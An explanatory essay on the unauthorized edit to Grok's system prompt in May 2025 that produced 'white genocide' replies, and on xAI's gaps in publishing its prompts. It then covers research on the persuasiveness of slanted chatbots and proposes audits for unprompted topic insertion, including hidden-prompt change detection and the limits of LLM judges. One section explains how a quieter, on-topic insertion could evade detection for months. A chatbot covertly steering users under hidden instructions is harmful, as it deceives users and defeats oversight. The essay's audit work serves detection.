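A prompt edit by one person would explain why the South Africa replies began suddenly and why xAI could stop them within a day. It is also an ordinary kind of failure, since someone with access could well skip the review at a company that changes its product quickly. The July explanation slightly strengthens xAI's credibility, because the company published embarrassing details about its own instructions when it could have blamed another employee.

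However, the replies would have started and stopped just as suddenly if a manager had approved the change and then withdrawn it once people noticed. The timing therefore doesn't help show whether the person who edited the prompt had permission. The public has only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorized, and the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

DiResta pointed out that this was the second time xAI had attributed a political instruction to someone acting alone. Both instructions suited Musk. The one in February protected him from criticism, and the one in May concerned a claim he had been promoting for years. People who distrust xAI see this as a sign that the orders came from its leadership. It could also mean that employees were guessing what Musk wanted, which would be a serious problem even if he had never asked for anything.

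Gizmodo suspected Musk. It noted that in 2023 he had demanded changes to the platform's algorithm after a post by President Joe Biden got far more views than his own. It added that 3:15 a.m. in California was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where Musk was about to land with Trump's delegation. The hour doesn't rule out Musk or anyone else with access, and Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof he was involved.

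An internal record could probably settle much of this by showing which account made the edit, who else knew about it and whether anyone approved it. xAI presumably has such a record, since it gave the time of the change almost to the minute, but has not let an outsider examine it.

Even if one employee did act alone, xAI still bears some responsibility. It had learned in February that a single person could insert a political instruction into Grok's prompt, and in May it happened again. The investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the replies looked like the result of a recent patch. He hoped they weren't, because it would be very bad if the people in control of widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly". xAI later confirmed that there had been a recent change, but attributed it to someone who was not supposed to have that control.

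### The promises since May

Outsiders can't see xAI's extra checks on employees, which *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* calls "unspecified", or its monitoring team. The July incident gives some indirect evidence about the team. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. But the update went live at 11 p.m. the night before and ran for 16 hours, so it would have stayed active until about 3 p.m. A team working around the clock should have been able to switch the bot off sooner.

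The promise to publish prompts is easier to check. On the day of the statement, xAI put files on GitHub, including the prompt that instructs Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to the mainstream. The Verge found in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies with public system prompts.

The instruction to be extremely skeptical may have caused Grok's reply about the Holocaust that same Thursday. Grok gave the figure of six million Jews killed, then said it was skeptical "without primary evidence", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). The next day, Grok blamed the unauthorized change of 14 May. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* attributes this explanation to xAI, but the words Mediaite quotes are Grok's own.

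The dates make Grok's explanation doubtful. The off-topic replies stopped on Wednesday, so xAI had probably removed the instruction before Grok answered the Holocaust question on Thursday. However, xAI hasn't said exactly when it restored the old prompt, and a single reply is too little evidence to identify a cause.

### How complete the published prompts were

GitHub records each change to a published file as a commit, so outsiders can see exactly which words xAI added or deleted. For example, Neumann and colleagues report that on 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it added a similar line three days later. On 15 July, xAI published fixes for Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. Willison (2025) quotes the new instruction, which told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis"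 instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the New York Times also used old prompts, giving Grok successive versions of its instructions and asking it 41 political questions. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Nobody can run the same test for 14 May without the missing instruction.

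The method also depends on Grok using the published prompt, and in July it wasn't. One of the three lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies was the one about offending people who are politically correct. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. This could have been an honest oversight, since xAI said that outdated code was involved, and the company may have published its main prompt file without noticing what other software was adding. But anyone relying on GitHub to learn what xAI was telling Grok would have missed one of the most important instructions.

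They might also have blamed the wrong line. The published prompt contained the instruction about politically incorrect claims, and the New York Times analysis connects it with the praise of Hitler, but xAI reported that its tests identified other lines.

Willison attributed part of the problem to xAI updating the GitHub files by hand. He recommended publishing new prompts automatically whenever the company deployed them. His article opened with a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not output its prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault, so it is weak evidence of secrecy.

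xAI also left some prompts out. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) took a favourable view of the GitHub collection and listed its contents: prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot and a feature that explains posts, plus text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The list doesn't include Grok's personas, such as a therapist and a romantic anime character. Those prompts came to light through a leak on Grok's own website, which 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes. One of them told Grok to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. For anyone worried about a chatbot promoting conspiracy theories, that was an important prompt to leave out.

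Companies other than xAI also publish incomplete prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compares five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the extra text covered tools and how to use them. Leaked prompts may be inaccurate, and there is no equivalent figure for Grok. Still, a company can publish a genuine prompt and leave out most of the instructions its model receives.

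### How promptly xAI updated them

During the July crisis, xAI published at least some changes quickly. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company removed the offending directive on 8 July. If that directive was the line about politically incorrect claims, the change appeared on GitHub within about a day, and the dates may differ only because of time zones.

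xAI later updated the prompts less often. A copy of its GitHub page from late October 2025 dates the last change to 2 September. The page also lists 46 open issues and 25 open pull requests, which are proposed edits. So members of the public did send the feedback xAI had asked for, although these numbers don't show whether anyone at the company read it.

Grok's behaviour kept changing. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports a test in which the researchers asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. Around the end of October 2025, Grok's ratings on the web varied from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November they had settled at 70 to 75, while its ratings through the developer interface had not changed. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers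 found no official documentation of one.

xAI may have published new prompts at around that time. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a tracker page from about May 2026, gives the last commit as six months earlier, which would be roughly November 2025. That date is too imprecise to show whether the commit covered the change that Scarso and colleagues noticed. The same page rates the project's responsiveness as "inactive".

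Between late November 2025 and mid-February 2026, the web answers of Grok's default model to the same question changed again. They had averaged about 72, but the later answer was zero in 13 of 15 attempts. If SourcePulse's date is roughly right, xAI published no new prompt that would explain the change. The cause may have been something other than a prompt, which further limits what the public can learn from these files. The files also cannot show that a prompt on GitHub is the one in use.

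By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. That is a little harsh on xAI, whose old files were still online, but xAI had not updated them for months, so they were of little use for checking what Grok was receiving. DiResta had warned in May 2025 that publication might be "transparency theater" and end quickly if it embarrassed Musk. xAI kept publishing through the embarrassing weeks of July, and the cause of the later gap in updates is unknown.

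The May instruction is still missing from xAI's published prompts. The company began publishing them only after the South Africa replies had stopped, although it could have added the instruction as an earlier version. In September 2025, The Decoder's summary of the New York Times analysis still attributed the change to a staffer acting alone. In 2026, PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* described the incident with two phrases from xAI's original statement, "an unauthorised modification" and "a specific response on a political topic". No fuller account from xAI had emerged by late 2026.

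## Whether the hedged replies promoted the claim

The motive behind the instruction made no difference to how the replies affected readers. People who say that Grok promoted the "white genocide" claim may mean that it got more people to think about the claim, or that it got more people to believe it. A hedged mention could get more people to think about the claim without getting more people to believe it. It could also damage Grok's reputation, which would change how readers take its later answers.

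### How news coverage directs attention

In media research, agenda-setting is the influence of the news on which subjects people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen remarked in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters to name the main issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and sorted the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts by subject.

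The issues the news emphasised were almost exactly those that voters named. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures are less impressive than they look, because there were only a handful of main issues to compare. McCombs and Shaw also acknowledged that a correlation did not prove their case. Editors might have been covering what voters already cared about, or both might have been reacting to the same events, such as the war in Vietnam.

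An experiment can rule out both explanations if the researchers decide when the news appears. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one for the stories to run in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and counted the posts on each policy area on Twitter (now X).

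On the first day after publication, posts on the policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the whole week the stories produced about 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's total, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. King and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind, since the same shift would occur if people who already agreed with the articles had posted more.

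So a few small outlets can get the public talking about a subject for several days. However, the researchers chose quiet weeks, and their articles were about the subject itself. In the week of 14 May, the first Afrikaner refugees had just landed, and Musk's post about the roadside crosses was on its way to 43 million views. Many people would have been discussing South Africa that week even if Grok had not brought it up.

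### How many people saw the replies on X

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, which covers May 2025, the median reply got 44 impressions, meaning that X displayed it 44 times, whether or not anyone read it. The typical audience was therefore tiny, but more than half of the prompts asked for information or verification, so it often included someone with some reason to take the reply seriously.

Other studies of the account give very different numbers.

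| Study | Period in 2025 | Median reply | Mean reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | 44 impressions, no likes | Not reported |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | 20 views, no likes | 147 views, 0.78 likes |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to October | Not reported | 38.8 likes, 3.74 reposts, 2.55 replies |

The median is the middle value when the replies are ranked by popularity, so a few very popular replies hardly affect it. The mean is the total divided by the number of replies, so one very popular reply can raise it a lot. If nine replies get 20 views each and a tenth gets 1,290, the median is 20 and the mean is 147, as in the second study. The median describes a typical reply, but the mean is better for estimating the total audience.

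This doesn't explain why the mean number of likes is about fifty times higher in the third study than in the second. Migliarini and colleagues probably collected a larger share of busy threads. Even in their sample, Grok's replies got fewer likes than people's replies, which averaged 54.5. The posts that started the threads had far larger audiences than either kind of reply, with a median of 39,304 views in the second study.

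None of these figures directly describes the off-topic replies of 14 May, and the first study excluded deleted posts, so it can't count those replies. Deleting the replies would have reduced their audience, but shared screenshots and links would have increased it.

Suppose that Grok posted 300 of these replies, which would fit Ars Technica's estimate of "dozens if not hundreds". At 44 impressions each, they would have had 13,200 impressions. At the later mean of 147 views, they would have had about 44,000. Musk's post about the crosses got nearly a thousand times as many views as the larger figure, so the replies would have reached few people directly by comparison.

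### Press coverage

The press probably carried the phrase "white genocide" to many more people than the replies did. PinkNews ran the story on Thursday and quoted one of the replies. The Daily Beast used the phrase in its headline, *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants*. News agencies sent their reports to papers around the world. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July, CBS News and PolitiFact both mentioned the May replies.

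Nobody seems to have counted the total coverage or its readers. The AI Incident Database's incomplete list has 22 press reports. If each had only 2,000 readers, their combined readership would have matched the larger estimate for the replies, and several of these outlets have far larger audiences. The packs in the 2017 experiments averaged about three outlets, most of them small, and still prompted public discussion.

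Journalists also rejected the claim more firmly than Grok, which had often called it contested or debated. PinkNews, for example, called it a far-right conspiracy theory. News readers, the largest audience for the claim, therefore saw a firmer denial than Grok's users had. The news stories also explained why the subject had come up, while Grok usually raised it in answers to unrelated questions without explanation.

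The replies almost certainly drew more attention to the claim, mostly by becoming news. How much more is unknown, because the refugees and Musk's own posts were drawing attention to the same subject, and some readers will have remembered only that a chatbot malfunctioned.

### What the replies probably did to belief

No published experiment appears to have shown people the May replies and then measured what they believed. The best available evidence comes from older experiments on denied and doubted claims and newer ones on slanted chatbots.

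The replies that leaned toward accepting the claim were the most likely to raise belief in it. The answer to "Are we fucked?" gave readers almost no cue to doubt the claim, and the reply under the landscape photo could have made readers harder to correct later by encouraging them to distrust mainstream denials.

Even-handed replies were the largest group among those journalists saved. The illusory truth effect and false balance both apply to these replies and push readers to take the claim more seriously. But repetition had only a small effect in the experiments, and someone who read a single reply would probably have changed their view only slightly, if at all.

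The denying replies are the hardest to judge. The reassuring results on one-sentence denials came from denials that fitted the story, unlike a denial of genocide in reply to a post about a home run. Such a denial might have made someone new to the claim slightly more suspicious, as in the 1992 experiments. But the two baseball replies also gave reasons for their denials. The replies most likely had almost no effect on belief.

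The claim is also an accusation against black South Africans and the politicians who supposedly encourage them. The innuendo effect could therefore have worsened some readers' impressions of them without convincing anyone that a genocide was happening. However, the headlines in the 1981 experiment were about strangers, and a stray sentence should have less effect on people's impressions of a country they already know something about.

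The closest test of a hedged chatbot answer is *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), in which people judged political headlines and some also saw an AI model's assessment of each one. Answers that expressed uncertainty about a false headline made people believe it more, and answers that wrongly called a true headline false made people believe it less. A revised version of the study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), reports that the model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its answers did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

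This is a reason for concern about replies such as the one under the puppy photo, which was written like a fact-check and ended in uncertainty. It is not conclusive, because the result on unsure answers came from a follow-up analysis rather than the main comparison. The participants had also already seen the false headline, so an unsure answer could have reassured them that it was at least plausible, whereas Grok's readers saw the claim and the doubt together.

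### Experiments with slanted chatbots

Researchers have also given chatbots a hidden slant and measured whether people's opinions shifted toward it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They added hidden text to each message that told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative, which is close to what an edited system prompt does. A third version of the model had no slant.

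In one task, participants talked with the model about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services. Their answers tended to move towards the model's slant, even when it opposed their own party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

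After talking to the unslanted model, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable towards the topics that liberals usually support, and the liberal version moved them no further. A chatbot can apparently shift opinion on an unfamiliar subject just by explaining it, even in a neutral tone. But every group talked to a chatbot, so some of that change could have happened anyway.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that opposed their users' views, supported them or took a balanced position. After the discussion, 59% of people with an opposing chatbot had changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those with a balanced one. This suggests open disagreement is more persuasive than balance. But the experiment had only 83 participants and no group without a chatbot, so the 31% can't be attributed to the balanced chatbot.

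People with firm opinions are harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued for higher or lower spending. Moderates tended to follow them, while participants at the ideological extremes more often rejected the argument or became surer of their original view. Most participants trusted the assistant and saw it as a neutral aide. If Grok's readers were similar, those at risk of being persuaded were people with no view on South Africa.

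Chatbots can be very persuasive when persuasion is the goal. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), an overview of research on chatbot persuasion, cites a study in which they often outperformed professional debaters paid to win. It also cites evidence that people resist chatbots less than humans because they see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading them.

All of these experiments used conversations about the subject in question. Fisher and colleagues' participants sent the model at least three messages per task, and it argued its side throughout. Grok's readers got a few sentences on a subject they hadn't asked about, usually with a hedge. The experiments show that a hidden instruction can change minds through a chatbot, but not that a passing mention can, and the effect of one off-topic reply was surely much smaller.

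In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) come closer to the setting on X. They collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, and then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. They found that chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. So people do update on short replies of this kind. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

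### Grok's reputation

The replies made Grok look ridiculous. Platformer saw no reason for anyone to trust it after that day, and journalists who retold the episode in July treated it as part of Grok's record. But ridicule in the press is weak evidence of what users thought. Bobek and colleagues did not measure trust, and no one seems to have surveyed the same people about Grok before and after the incident.

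People kept using Grok after May. Mei and colleagues found an average of about 23,000 posts an hour mentioning @grok between August and November 2025. One week had an exceptional 7.1 million, possibly because the Grok account had just posted a marketing video that got more than 78 million views. Some users called Grok a mouthpiece for Musk. Others accused it of serving the left and the mainstream media, often because it had rejected a conspiracy theory. Some still asked it whether there was a white genocide in South Africa, the claim it had mishandled in May.

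A worse reputation should make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read that the chatbot was biased against their party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed 28% of the effect. People who got that warning wrote more, argued more, and afterwards trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. Fisher and colleagues had found that participants who noticed the slant were no less affected by it, but they had not randomly assigned who would notice. The later experiment did randomly assign its warnings, so it is better evidence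 of whether suspicion reduces persuasion.

Suspicion can also lead people to reject accurate answers. ChatGPT was right in those conversations, and the warning left more people with their mistaken beliefs. Likewise, anyone who stopped trusting Grok because of its off-topic replies would have had less reason to accept the accurate answers it gave when asked about the genocide claim itself.

### The case against promotion

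The best argument that Grok did not promote the claim is that several of its replies rejected it, and some cited a court ruling or the police's view of the motives. A person who had never heard of the supposed genocide could have learned of the claim and the case against it at the same time.

The replies were also so out of place that they exposed the tampering within two days. Millions of people may have first heard of the claim as a conspiracy theory that a malfunctioning chatbot kept repeating, which does little to promote it. Platformer argued that the irrelevance of the replies "all but ensured" the project would backfire. It also quoted the writer Max Read, who thought Musk's attempts to control Grok might work against him. People may be in awe of an AI that seems to work by magic, but if they know its owner can adjust its politics, they can distrust it as they would a newspaper.

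This argument is persuasive about belief. The mocking coverage probably reached far more readers than the replies did, so the episode as a whole may well have left fewer people believing in a white genocide. The argument is weaker about attention, because ridicule also spreads a subject. DiResta, who studies propaganda, pointed out that propagandists use repetition and framing to shape what people take to be real. On that view, it matters that so many people spent a day discussing this claim rather than another, just as the refugees were in the news.

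But the argument depends on the insertion having been clumsy. Suppose the instruction had told Grok to mention the claim only occasionally, and only in answers about South Africa, farming, crime or refugees. Somebody who asked about land reform might then have read that "some describe the attacks on white farmers as genocide, though this is debated". Because the remark was on topic, the reader would not have found it odd or worth a screenshot. With nothing to ridicule, the press would not have corrected the claim, and Grok's reputation would have stayed intact.

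Such an insertion could also run for much longer. Suppose Grok was posting 100,000 replies a day and one in a thousand contained the remark. That would be 100 a day, or 9,000 in three months. At a mean of 147 views each, those replies would get about 1.3 million views, thirty times the larger estimate for the May replies. The traffic and the rate are guesses, but a rare mention that lasts for months can easily get more views than a frequent one that lasts half a day.

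This quieter version would have drawbacks for whoever wanted to spread the claim. Many people who ask about South African farms have already heard the claim, so the remark would introduce it to fewer people. Without the news coverage, total attention would probably be lower than in May. Each reader would still get only a hedged sentence, with whatever small effect that has.

The effect on belief could still be worse than in May, because nearly all readers would see the weak hedge and hardly any would see a journalist's firmer denial. The remark would also be hard to object to. A good answer about farm attacks might well mention the genocide claim to say that it is false, and a reader who saw "this is debated" instead could not tell that an instruction lay behind it. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant in this way. To detect such an intervention, someone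 would have to count how often a chatbot raises a subject across many prompts, because no single reply would look wrong.

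## 2025 and 2026: measuring mentions nobody asked for

Most tests of chatbots score one answer at a time. Grok's reply about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, which was accurate but off topic, would have passed both a test of factual accuracy and a toxicity test, which looks for insults, threats and slurs.

Tests of political stance usually use direct questions about the subject. Grok answered direct questions about white genocide fairly well on 14 May, so it could have passed such a test on the day it was malfunctioning. Testers who scored the off-topic replies instead would probably have counted "skeptical of both sides" as neutral.

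These tests score what the model writes about a subject but not whether the subject belongs in the answer, so a hedged but irrelevant insertion can pass all of them.

### The unprompted mention rate

The unprompted mention rate is the share of answers to unrelated prompts that mention a given subject. Grok's replies about HBO and Henderson would each count as a mention, however Grok hedged the claim. Its fact check of the roadside crosses would be left out of the calculation, because South Africa was relevant to that question.

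Marketing researchers already use a similar measure. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) defines a brand mention rate as the share of answers that contain a brand's name, and separately measures how often answers recommend the brand. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) counts negative mentions too. Both separate salience from endorsement, as a test of Grok's replies would have to. But the prompts in the forecasting study ask for the kind of product the brand sells, so a mention there is at least relevant to the question.

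A rate means little without a baseline from before the change. Lift is the rate after the change divided by the rate before it. If a word appears in 0.2% of answers in October and 0.55% in November, the lift is 2.75, or a rise of 175%. Some baselines are very close to zero, as the one for mentions of South Africa in Grok's answers about baseball must have been. When the baseline is exactly zero, lift is undefined, so the tester has to report the difference between the two rates instead.

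Testers have to collect the baseline in advance, because older models can become unavailable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which compares two releases of Grok, notes that nobody can query Grok 3 any more.

To measure the rate of unprompted mentions, a tester would write a fixed set of neutral prompts on topics such as recipes, film plots and sports results. Grok went off topic most when the prompt had no clear subject, so the set should also include a bare "is this true?" under an ordinary photograph. The tester would give the model each prompt several times, because its output is partly random, and save the answers.

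A judge, either a person or another model, would then decide whether each mention is relevant to the prompt, and only afterward score its stance. If the judge did both at once, it might mistake an irrelevant passage for helpful context because the passage was accurate and well hedged. The tester would repeat the whole process whenever the company changed the system prompt or the model, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes.

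In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put a fixed set of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The answers to some questions could change with the news, while others should have stayed the same. If answers to the stable questions changed, the likely cause was a change to the model. The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched no announced update.

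Nearly all those questions were about the election, so the study did not measure unprompted mentions. But prompts unrelated to the topic have the same advantage as the study's stable questions. The arrival of Afrikaner refugees on 12 May made South Africa relevant to questions about refugees, but not to questions about a puppy.

The tester also has to use the same product as the public. In November 2025, Grok's answers changed on the web but not through the developer interface. The 14 May edit affected the @grok account's own prompt, so a test through the developer interface could have missed it.

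### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model inserts a subject into a share p of its answers, at random. The chance that one answer is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. The table shows the result for several insertion rates. The costs assume answers of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) at $12 per million tokens, the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use for their own estimates.

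| Insertion rate | Answers for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.07 |
| 1% | 299 | $0.72 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $7.19 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $71.89 |

By the same calculation, a tester who finds no insertions in 300 answers can be 95% confident that the insertion rate is below about 1%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

By these figures, a set of 300 prompts run every hour would probably have revealed the fault of 14 May within an hour or two of the edit at 3:15 a.m., even if it affected only one reply in a hundred. Users didn't notice it until that afternoon. At 72 cents a run, the hourly test would cost about $6,300 a year, which is little for a company that has promised to monitor its chatbot around the clock.

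The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* points out that repeated answers to one question are not. Suppose an insertion always happens on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. With 300 different prompts, the tester has a 95% chance of finding it. With 30 prompts asked ten times each, the chance falls to 26%, because the repeats add nothing. If the insertion instead occurs at random across answers, both designs work equally well. Since the tester doesn't know which is true, spending most of the budget on different prompts is safer.

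A single unprompted mention is enough to show a change only when the baseline rate is practically zero. If a subject already turns up in 1% of answers, a test needs about 2,300 answers from before the change and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In the tests described so far, the tester knew which subject to look for. They could search the answers for "South Africa", "Boer" and "genocide" and read the few that matched. But before 14 May, nobody had reason to search answers about baseball for those words.

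A tester could instead compare how often every word appears before and after an update, but many words can seem to become more common by chance. Suppose the tester collects the same number of answers from each period, and a word appears in five answers in total. If the update made no difference, each of the five is equally likely to come from either period, so the chance that all five come from after the update is 1 in 2⁵, or 1 in 32. That looks like decent evidence for one word, but among 10,000 such words, about 310 would show the same pattern by luck.

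To keep the chance of even one false alarm across 10,000 words below 5%, the tester would have to ignore any new word that appears fewer than 18 times, since 10,000 divided by 2¹⁸ is about 4%. At an insertion rate of 1%, collecting 18 appearances takes 1,800 answers on average, compared with the 300 needed by a tester who knew the subject.

A genuine update also changes the frequency of many words for harmless reasons, so a person still has to read the list. One sensible approach is to find candidate words in half of the answers and test only those words on the other half.

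Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues automate something similar in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). Their system gives two versions of a model the same prompts, and another model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes in plain words how the versions differ. A judge then scores fresh answers against that description without being told which version wrote them. The system keeps the descriptions that distinguish the two versions, and applies a statistical correction meant to limit false discoveries to about 5% of the differences it reports.

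In one experiment, the researchers secretly instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas. The system identified the persona in every run from prompts meant to probe other traits, and about 65% of those groups of prompts revealed it. This is encouraging because a fixed benchmark would have found only the differences its designers had thought of. But a persona affects most of what a model writes. If an insertion affects only 1% of answers, about 82% of batches of 20 will contain no example for the system to describe.

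Another option is to ask a judge whether an answer contains any hidden influence. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested this in *Unknown Unknowns* with ten kinds of influence. Two of them were strategic vagueness, with phrases such as "some experts believe", and political manipulation, which can work by setting the agenda. Grok's replies fit both descriptions fairly well.

When the researchers told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Without that hint, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulated answers. The later GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulated ones.

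Half of the answers in that test were manipulated. In real use the share would be far smaller, and this drastically reduces precision, the share of flagged answers that really are manipulated. If π is the share of manipulated answers,

precision = (hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π)).

If 100 of 10,000 answers contain an insertion, the judge, with the better of GPT-4.1's two results, would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 990 clean answers, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

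Newer models may come closer to that. Judging whether South Africa is relevant to a question about baseball should also be easier than judging whether an answer is covertly manipulative. The test did not cover relevance, so the error rates for it could be much lower than these.

### OpenAI's goblins

The most detailed public measurement of unwanted mentions concerns the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

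These figures did not seem especially alarming at the time, which was reasonable because a word can become 175% more common and still be rare. If it went from 1 answer in 10,000 to 2.75, most users would never see it. At the lower rate, an outsider would need roughly 30,000 answers for a good chance of finding a single mention of a goblin. OpenAI could search its production traffic, but it looked for the right word only because one employee happened to notice it.

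With GPT-5.4, both users and employees noticed a larger increase. This time the company broke the mentions down by personality, which is how it found that the 2.5% of responses in the "Nerdy" style contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rate:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78.

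Nerdy responses thus mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The share of responses with a goblin may differ by less, because one response can contain several mentions. An auditor who tested only the default personality would have seen a small fraction of the problem. Even a random sample of 300 responses would have included only seven or eight Nerdy ones.

The Nerdy system prompt explained part of the habit, since it told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. To look for other causes, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, examine outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and receives scores for them. Codex compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Comparing within a task was a good control because a task about a fantasy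 game is likely to produce goblins under any scoring rule. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. The company tracked the mention rate during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt remained much lower. This probably happened because later training reused some of the model's own answers as examples. If some of those answers mentioned goblins, the model learned to mention them more often, and the next batch of examples contained even more.

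OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt to suppress these mentions.

The goblin mentions were harmless metaphors, and no one had asked the model to promote goblins. The case is still useful because the company measured the mentions, found where they were concentrated and traced a cause. Outsiders with enough of the model's answers could have measured the rise in mentions, but they had no access to the reward or the training data.

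### Detecting a changed instruction from outside

The May instruction was an edit to a hidden prompt, and outsiders can sometimes detect such an edit without seeing the prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted other researchers' statistical test for whether two chatbots share a system prompt. An auditor asks the model a few general questions many times, then asks them again later. A separate program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents the answer's meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings from each occasion and measures how similar the two averages are.

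Some difference will appear by chance. To estimate how much, the auditor pools the earlier and later answers to each question, divides them at random into two new groups, measures the similarity again, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor reports a change.

Kröger and Barkett simulated edits to a chatbot, rather than monitoring a live one, by giving the same model two different system prompts. They also included pairs with identical prompts to check for false alarms. In one experiment, the altered prompts gave the model a religious outlook. In another, they made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the Moon landing was staged, with instructions to let this influence its answers without saying so. The questions in that experiment covered topics such as education and economic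 inequality.

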